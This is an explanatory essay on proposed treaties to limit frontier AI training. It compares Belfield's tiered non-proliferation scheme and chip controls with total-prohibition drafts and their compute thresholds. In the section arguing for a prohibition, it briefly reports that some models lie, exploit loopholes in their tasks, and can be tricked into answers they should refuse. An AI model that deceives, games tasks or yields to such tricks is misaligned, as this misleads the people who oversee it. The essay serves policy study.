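# Treaty models for limiting frontier AI training: tiered non-proliferation and total prohibition

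## What a treaty on AI training would control, and the two families of treaty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually those trained with the most computation. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed treaties to limit the training of such models. Some worry mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks or help in making biological weapons. Others fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that nobody will be able to control it. Many of them model their proposals on arms control treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and prohibits its other members from acquiring them, while the biological and chemical weapons conventions prohibit every member from having those weapons.

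No binding treaty limited AI training as of early December 2026. The Council of Europe's AI convention deals with human rights and democracy, not with training. It had not entered into force by September, when it had only one of the five ratifications it needs, the European Union's, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In November, countries at a UN conference on autonomous weapons extended their talks by two years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The United States and China have agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super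 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but American officials now use that phrase for AI of any kind.

### Why proposals aim at training

A developer trains a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, the model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Software feeds it text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until they encode general patterns in the data. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at a task), so that it follows instructions and handles particular kinds of work. When the trained model is then used to answer requests, which is called inference, its parameters don't change.

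Pre-training is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but a developer can postpone it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. This was one company's voluntary decision, and the company can reverse it.

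A treaty that governs only the use of models acts late. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then, someone may have stolen the parameters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, have written a draft treaty article by article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, and that controls on running models are more invasive.

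Training on this scale is also hard to hide. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which few firms can make. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used for comparison, at about $500,000. At that price, ten thousand cost over $300 million, not including the building or power. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies worldwide, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

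Computing power, or compute, is therefore "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", in the words of Girish Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals. Inspectors can find a data centre, governments can block chip sales to it, and both can count its chips. Training algorithms and data are much harder to control this way, because algorithms are hard to quantify and there is no standard measure of the amount and quality of training data.

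All of this assumes that capability will keep depending on very large amounts of compute. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if developers found significantly better algorithms or learned to spread a training run across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research into training methods as well as large training runs, since progress could otherwise continue through whichever one a treaty still allowed. This makes their proposal much more intrusive than a limit on chips, and they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

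### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication, for instance). Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate the total with one line of multiplication:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds*

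Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second (9.89 × 10¹⁴) in the 16-bit number format that Scher and colleagues use for their definitions. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would perform 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 2.6 × 10⁶, or roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same cluster about 47 days.

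A treaty has to settle details that the formula leaves open. For example, chips can run faster in less precise number formats. Scher and colleagues would count those operations in full, so that a developer could not lower its total by switching formats. They would also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and set a separate, lower limit for post-training.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk". Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Among the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The highest of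 these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest.

The table converts these lines into training times, using the same assumptions as the example above. It includes a column for sixteen chips because Scher and colleagues would leave clusters up to that size unmonitored.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 35 hours | 3 minutes |
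| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, start of monitoring | 15 days | 34 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge; Scher and colleagues, ban on larger post-training runs | 5 months | 6 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues; Scher and colleagues, ban on larger training runs | 4 years | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 40 years | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues argue that the sixteen-chip limit makes an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware infeasibly slow. That looks right for their main ban line, which sixteen chips would need four years to reach, on hardware that would be obsolete. But the same chips need only about two weeks to cross the line at which monitoring begins, so the argument fails there. The table also shows that 10²⁴ is a low ceiling, since a cluster of 10,000 chips can reach it over a weekend. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models with freely downloadable parameters,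 took roughly four and five times that amount, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

Compute measures what goes into a model and is only a proxy for capability. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods and data improve, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties to their treaty meet at least once a year to revise its thresholds. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, but a developer can measure it only after at least partly training the model. The planned compute total is known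 before training starts, which is a strong argument for using compute in a treaty meant to prevent certain models from being built.

### Two families of treaty

A tiered treaty gives different classes of state different rights and duties. The states already ahead keep what they have, perhaps with new obligations, and the rest accept tighter limits in exchange for something they want, which in Belfield's version is chips. Each state would regulate frontier training at home, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor and certify that regulation. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only certified states could import advanced chips. The largest training runs could then move into a partnership between the United States and its allies. Any state can in principle earn the certificate, so these classes are less rigid than those of the Non-Proliferation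 Treaty, which gives privileged status only to states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. A place in the partnership, however, depends on an alliance with the United States.

A total prohibition forbids the same activity to every party. The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the draft also bans steps that lead materially towards it, including every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had succeeded for several years and the world had controls against misuse. They think this could take decades. Support for a prohibition extends beyond specialists. Tens of thousands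 of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for one until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public backing. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

### Tiers of states and tiers of activity

The word "tier" can refer to classes of state or classes of activity. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, what a government may do with nuclear material depends on which class its state belongs to. The annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead list chemicals in schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have, and the rules for a given schedule are the same in every member state.

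Compute thresholds are similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone may conduct a training run below 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, is monitored and may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is prohibited. The same limits apply to every state. Some other drafts make an exception for one institution. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's proposal would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and would prohibit even that laboratory from training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

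A single treaty can have tiers of both kinds, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Its bands of activity are the same for all parties, but some parties have more power to run the agreement. An Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites). It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The other parties must obey the same limits but have no seat unless the council expands. Governments that don't join would fare even worse, because the parties would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues argue that a two-member council reflects who holds power over AI and keeps the agreement easy to amend. Even if they are right, the treaty is equal only in what it forbids, so anyone who objects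 to unequal treaties needs to specify whether they mean unequal limits or unequal governance.

The usual objection is that a treaty would create an incumbent freeze, fixing the advantage of the states already ahead and stopping others from catching up. A treaty that sorts states into classes can do this openly, and a uniform ban can do it through its starting date. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, including some that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and would permit up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on them. A country whose companies own such models would keep them, while a latecomer would be barred from using the same compute to build its own. Yet Scher and colleagues reasonably list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, because the leader could no longer extend its advantage by training something larger. How much of a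 freeze results depends on what a latecomer can still obtain through methods that need less compute, by copying, or by paying for access.

Supporters of a tiered treaty accept inequality between states in order to get an agreement that the leading states would sign. Supporters of a total prohibition reply that no state can be exempt, because a superintelligence would endanger everyone regardless of who built it. Others oppose both treaties, either because they doubt that limits on training would work or because they do not want the technology held back. President Trump opposes them for the latter reason. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, by which he means AI in general.

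## The case for a tiered non-proliferation treaty

A treaty with unequal terms has to give the states on the worse terms a reason to join. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members give up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate on disarmament. Supporters of a tiered AI treaty hope for a similar trade, but some of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's articles apply to AI much more easily than others.

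### The nuclear bargain, article by article

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. An AI version would bar the leading states from handing over the parameters of frontier models or helping others train their own. But companies own most of these models and sell access to them worldwide, so the treaty would have to settle whether paid access counts as a transfer. It would also have to ban open-weight models, at least at the frontier, because anyone can download their parameters. Both leading states are currently moving towards open models. China wants the whole world to adopt its models, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more American ones to counter them, according to Associated Press'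 *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

In Article II, all the other parties make the matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. In an AI treaty, the lower tier would promise not to train models above a compute threshold. This is a larger sacrifice, because a country without nuclear weapons can still build reactors, whereas a country that gives up frontier training gives up a product with uses across its whole economy. Belfield expects compute thresholds to rise over time as the frontier moves, so that they only ever cover a few systems. The lower tier would then gradually gain the right to train what had once been frontier models, but would always stay behind the frontier.

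Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning the declarations, accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all the material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, and its agreement with the agency must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, but no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. Belfield borrows this supply rule for his own scheme and applies it to AI chips.

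The inspection rule would be nearly useless for AI if copied literally, because it would send inspectors to countries with no frontier developers and exempt the United States and China, which lead the field. An AI treaty would need to inspect the upper tier first. Accounting would also be harder. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but a chip training a forbidden model looks exactly like one answering customers' questions, and the same chip can do both on the same day.

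Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right of all parties to use nuclear energy peacefully and requires those that can to help the others, especially in developing countries. This works partly because most power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which nobody can turn into a bomb without enriching it further. AI has no equivalent, since the same model parameters can be used in a hospital or a cyberattack. In a reply to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, an American member of an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI, notes that arms control has struggled wherever military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. With AI, even a drone that carries the software looks much like one that doesn't, and a government that opened its systems to prove compliance might expose their weaknesses.

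The closest precedent for sharing AI is Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. It entitled states without nuclear weapons to the benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding the cost of research and development. Articles I and II rule out any transfer of the explosive itself, so the nuclear-weapon states would have kept the devices and provided a service, much as AI companies do when they sell access to models that run on their own servers. If the pricing rule were applied to AI, a company could charge these customers for running a model but not for developing it, so someone else would have to pay for the training.

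Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date", but it sets no deadline. Belfield's scheme has no counterpart to this article. The leading states could promise to negotiate limits on their own training runs, or they could promise to let others catch up. The nuclear treaty could never offer the second promise, because it exists to keep the number of nuclear powers down. An AI treaty might, for example, lift its restrictions on a state after a set number of years of clean inspections. Cutbacks by the leading states would be harder to prove than nuclear disarmament, because a developer that deletes a model but keeps the code, data and chips can train it again within months.

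Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date was eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify. An AI treaty could likewise limit upper-tier status to states where a training run above a set size had taken place before a past date. But nuclear weapons built in 1966 remained useful for years, whereas a model from 2026 will soon be out of date, so upper-tier states would insist on the right to go on training. Granting that right could let the gap between the tiers keep growing, while refusing it would bring the treaty close to a total prohibition.

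The nuclear treaty is also very hard to amend. Article VIII requires the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. A compute threshold that needs revising every year or so couldn't depend on that procedure, so the drafters would have to put it in an annex that a technical body could update.

### Belfield's four institutions

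In his September 2024 plan, Belfield presents each of the four institutions as an extension of something governments had already begun. He starts with national law that applies extra scrutiny above a compute threshold. He treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard, although the EU's threshold is a tenth of that. At first, a developer would only notify its government of a planned training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators must produce), and eventually it would need approval. The government would also set security standards to prevent theft of the model, audit large data centres and collect usage reports from them, and decide whether the finished model was safe enough to release. It could stop a company that refused to comply from accumulating the chips for a frontier run.

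These rules would affect very few companies. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use about 10²⁹ FLOP. The data centre would need the computing power of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He therefore thinks international governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Political support is less certain. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has pushed back against stronger AI regulation, arguing that it could help China overtake the United States. If the United States has no strong domestic regime, an international agency will have nothing to certify in one of the two countries where certification matters most.

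Besides monitoring compliance, the International AI Agency would set safeguards standards and help spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield takes this combination from the IAEA's statute, under which that agency must promote atomic energy as well as guard against its military use. He expects the AI agency to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes as they test models together and agree on good practice. Its early checks would be modest, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised to publish. Remote monitoring would come later, and inspections of data centres later still; the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

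In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a somewhat different body, the International AI Organisation. According to Belfield, it would certify jurisdictions on how well they regulate AI, as international bodies do for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Belfield's agency would instead monitor companies and data centres directly and might carry out its own inspections. He calls this a difference of degree, but it matters a good deal when a government is hiding its own training run, because its regulator can't be relied on to report the run. Certifying jurisdictions is less intrusive and so easier for states to accept, and it should work where a government wants to control its companies.

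The Secure Chips Agreement provides enforcement by banning large chip exports to uncertified states. Its members could lift the ban for a state that later complied. To track exports, they would give each chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. Each holder would be responsible for its chips, and auditors would check a random sample. Later generations of chips might reveal their location, or stop working unless an outside party kept renewing permission to use them.

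Belfield thinks the threat of refusal would be effective for two reasons. The most advanced chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The controls would also leave nearly all trade in chips alone. Belfield and others estimated in an earlier paper that the controlled chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

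The allied partnership would include private companies as well as governments. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received different levels of access depending on how much they paid. The partners would first build one large cluster and train one model as a pilot. If it succeeded, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private companies could then join the partnership or work on smaller models. No law would ban companies outside the partnership from frontier training, but they couldn't get the chips for it.

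Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and protection against misuse, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements and are not based on measurements. He also concedes that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further, and that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

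### What the lower tier would receive

The main benefit of joining is access to chips, which Belfield makes the incentive for each of his proposed institutions. This access is valuable to a state that wants its own AI industry, but it is a weaker promise than the nuclear treaty makes. Article IV describes peaceful nuclear energy as an inalienable right, while the Secure Chips Agreement would give a state permission that depended on its certificate.

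States could also receive access to models. In one version, people in the participating countries would send requests to a model on the partnership's servers. In the other, a licensed company or public agency in each country would receive the parameters, adapt the model to local needs and offer domestic access. Belfield likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that licensees did not copy the model or train it further to give it dangerous abilities. A local copy is worth more to the receiving country because nobody abroad can cut off the service, but it is riskier for everyone else because a stolen file is very hard to recover.

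Both versions are for members of the partnership, which would be American allies. Belfield says much less about what the rest of the world would get. He mentions the moral argument that people everywhere should share AI's benefits because they bear some of its risk, but he observes that many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, poorer countries obtained a share of benefits in exchange for access to their genetic resources. They might bargain similarly over AI, using the data that developers train on or their help in preventing misuse. Belfield leaves the terms of any such deal, and these countries' bargaining power, to further research. The nuclear treaty's promise on peaceful use was also vague, but it was at least in the text and named developing countries.

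As part of France's plans for its AI summit, Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would cover less than 1% of the cost of the frontier cluster that Belfield expected by 2030.

A say in decisions would be another form of compensation. Belfield considers running the partnership by consensus, by majority vote (as the IAEA's General Conference does) or by votes weighted according to contributions. He thinks the United States would accept none of these, because it could be blocked or outvoted. More probably, the American government would make the main decisions and notify or consult its partners. Allies would still have some influence, because they could leave with their money and resources. The Netherlands and Taiwan each control a step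 in chip production that is essential to the project, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Unequal access without a treaty

Supporters of a tiered treaty can point out that access to AI is already unequal. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and allies later joined it in restricting sales, mainly to limit what China could buy or build. These restrictions were still preventing China from getting the most advanced chips in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Two of the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also restrict access to their models in China. China has responded by accusing the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

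These controls create tiers without the other parts of the nuclear bargain. The supplying governments set the terms, no international agency judges whether a country deserves to be on the list, and nobody has promised the excluded countries anything in return. Countries that are already shut out might therefore gain from a treaty that set out how to qualify, while those that can buy chips now would be accepting a new condition. Belfield expects some resistance from large importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

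### Why the leading states might sign

The most persuasive part of the case is that few governments would have to agree at the start. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement needs the active participation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the production of advanced chips. The other four are American allies or partners, and all five already cooperate on export controls. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it.

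Belfield's comparison between chips and enriched uranium explains why such a small group would have so much power. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are difficult to make, so a regime that controls their production can prevent weapons without watching every physicist. Frontier training needs chips that are similarly scarce. Several near-monopolies in the chip supply chain earn high profits, which would normally attract competitors, and Belfield infers from competitors' failure to break in that the barriers are very high. He also notes that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and concludes that this concentration is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. The comparison works well for chip production but is weaker once the chips have been sold, because the same chips can train many models, while a bomb uses up its uranium.

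The supplying states would also have their own reasons to join. A dangerous model trained abroad could harm them, and strict rules at home would put their companies at a disadvantage if a competitor could move to a "compute haven", Belfield's term for a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. They would therefore have little reason to sell chips to such a country. Once the agreement existed, other governments would want to join to keep buying chips, even if they had not supported it, so membership could spread far beyond the states that originally agreed on the danger.

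China is the obvious difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger over the export controls and American fear of espionage. He rules China out of the development partnership altogether. This is a large departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union joined as a nuclear-weapon state with the same privileges as the United States. Belfield's scheme would put China in the lower tier, so the Chinese government would have much less reason to sign. Kahl cites American and Soviet cooperation on the nuclear treaty, at the height of the Cold War, as a reason to think that the United States and China could cooperate on AI. A treaty with both countries in the upper tier would be closer to that precedent, but the United States would have to give up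 its attempt to hold China back.

The two governments are not yet close to either arrangement. Their leaders reached no formal AI agreement when they met in Washington in September 2026, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that month that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises anyway.

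American and Chinese experts have proposed measures that borrow from nuclear arms control, but these don't amount to a non-proliferation treaty. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, presents one American and one Chinese view. The American author, Sisson, argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, an agreed definition of human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures concern how armed forces use AI and would apply equally to both countries. They would not limit training or the spread of AI to other states, and neither government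 has publicly endorsed them.

Belfield accepts that critics could accuse his chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, of arrogance and of unfairly allowing some states a dangerous capability while denying it to others. He replies that both American parties support export controls, which will continue whatever happens to his proposal. Those controls currently cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas his agreement would at least let a country regain access if inspectors could verify its assurances. He defends the partnership by arguing that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies, and that several democratic governments together would be more legitimate owners than one company or one state. These are reasonable replies to someone who expects the present situation to continue, but they are less convincing to someone who would prefer a treaty that bars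 every state from training such models.

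## The case for a total prohibition

A tiered treaty makes sense only if frontier AI is less dangerous in some hands than in others. Supporters of a total prohibition deny that this is true of superintelligence. They want the leading states to accept the same limit on training as everyone else, set well below the level suspected to be dangerous, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

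### Why the builder's identity would not matter

Scher and colleagues argue that because training sets a model's parameters automatically, engineers can't write a goal into a model or correct a bad one the way they would fix a line of code. Developers already fail to stop users from tricking models into giving answers they should refuse, and some models lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once models are so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. Good intentions wouldn't help, because a cautious government would know no more than a reckless one about how to control a superintelligence.

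Nuclear weapons are different because they do nothing until someone decides to use them. It matters who has them, and a treaty that only keeps the number of owners small is still worth having. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which remains in force. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of even one superintelligence to a large-scale nuclear war, so their ban would have to prevent every attempt to build one, anywhere in the world.

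The evidence for a danger this large is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which a minority (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that 10% is more than enough to justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But engineers can test a reactor's parts and calculate how often they fail, and nobody has a comparable basis for the 10%.

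One alternative to a long halt is to have AI do the safety research. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and it is a main aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers. If it worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they warn that a model may become dangerous before it is capable enough to solve the problem. The approach is therefore a gamble, but anyone who rates its chances highly has a reason to prefer a shorter pause.

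Others would rather build defences, as societies have done against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could get the new tools first.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, and they hope this will win over people who don't fear losing control of AI. But these other risks don't support a ban without exceptions. A government that worries mainly about foreign cyberattacks would be willing to prohibit frontier training everywhere except at home. The case for binding every state depends on the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence.

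### Setting a limit without knowing where danger begins

Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Scher and colleagues therefore set a low compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because they think setting it too high would be far more harmful than setting it too low.

The obvious objection to this limit is that people already use models above it, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that training methods will have improved by the time a treaty enters into force, so the limit needs a margin. They also point out that arms treaties have often set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to remove more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

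The safety margin may already be gone. If training efficiency has kept tripling every year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would train a model roughly as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, when they assessed which models looked safe. The drafters would then have to lower their limit to keep the same margin, though the efficiency gain alone does not make such a model dangerous.

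Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until a model shows alarming abilities before stopping. They say governments might notice too late, and that delay would make any treaty harder to enforce, because more countries would own large numbers of chips and some might have built secret data centres. This is a good argument for agreeing on controls early, but a weaker one for any particular limit, since a limit ten times higher would also benefit from an early start. A low limit would also definitely deprive people of whatever useful models developers would otherwise have built, while the danger is less certain.

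### Why the leaders would have to stop too

If only the most cautious countries stopped, the others would catch up and continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to restrain other countries, one of those countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to stop first and then use their influence to bring in the rest.

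A universal ban gives an advantage to anyone who breaks it secretly. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between risking a hidden foreign project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. They argue that cheating would bring no real gain, because a superintelligence would threaten the cheater too. But this would deter only governments that believed it. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would expect to gain a great deal from building one, and even more while the ban held its rivals back. Inspections would therefore matter most for governments that did not accept the argument.

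A third possibility is to ban national projects and allow a single international one. Supporters of a prohibition have disagreed about this option since their first drafts.

### The 2023 compute cap and the exempt laboratory

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the earliest full treaty texts. Scholefield and colleagues credit it to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would prohibit civilian and military AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need safeguards such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The treaty would also prohibit AI at or above human level, regardless of the compute used.

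This draft was stricter than the later one by Scher and colleagues in that it prohibited possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so GPT-4 would have become illegal to run. It was much weaker on enforcement. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips but would only promise to negotiate later about an international agency and about letting independent evaluators into their territory.

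That agency would research very powerful AI as well as police the cap. It could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that superintelligence could be built and used safely. Miotti leaves open whether the agency could train models above the cap to obtain that evidence. According to Scholefield and colleagues, another paper by Miotti and Wasil explicitly allows this by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a joint international laboratory, like the one in Tolga Bilge's draft, for models above a "tolerable" level of risk.

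An international laboratory exempt from the ban could study how powerful models go wrong, which is difficult without such models. It would also give states a reason to join, since they would share in its results, and it might attract experts whom an inspectorate could not. Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless reject any such exemption. Their position fits the argument for a ban better, because an international laboratory would be no better at controlling a superintelligence than a national one. It would probably be more careful than a company in a race, but it would also concentrate the most dangerous research in a place that every member state had a motive to spy on.

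This dispute is partly about timing. MAGIC would start work while everyone else stopped. Scher and colleagues also foresee an internationally monitored development project, but only as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

### A treaty that halts training only when audits fail

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, but crossing it would trigger scrutiny instead of a ban. Public evaluators with access to each model's inner workings would test it at intervals during development, and other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The same rules would apply to companies and armed forces. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective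 only if both the United States and China joined.

This would restrict development much less than a general ban, because developers could continue for as long as their models passed. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can prove little. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The British government's AI institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Tests can also exaggerate danger, since a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon.

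The treaty's effect would therefore depend on who bore the burden of proof. No developer can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring developers to do so would amount to a prohibition, whereas most training would go ahead if auditors had to prove that a model was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on developers, but they leave the standard of proof to the institutes.

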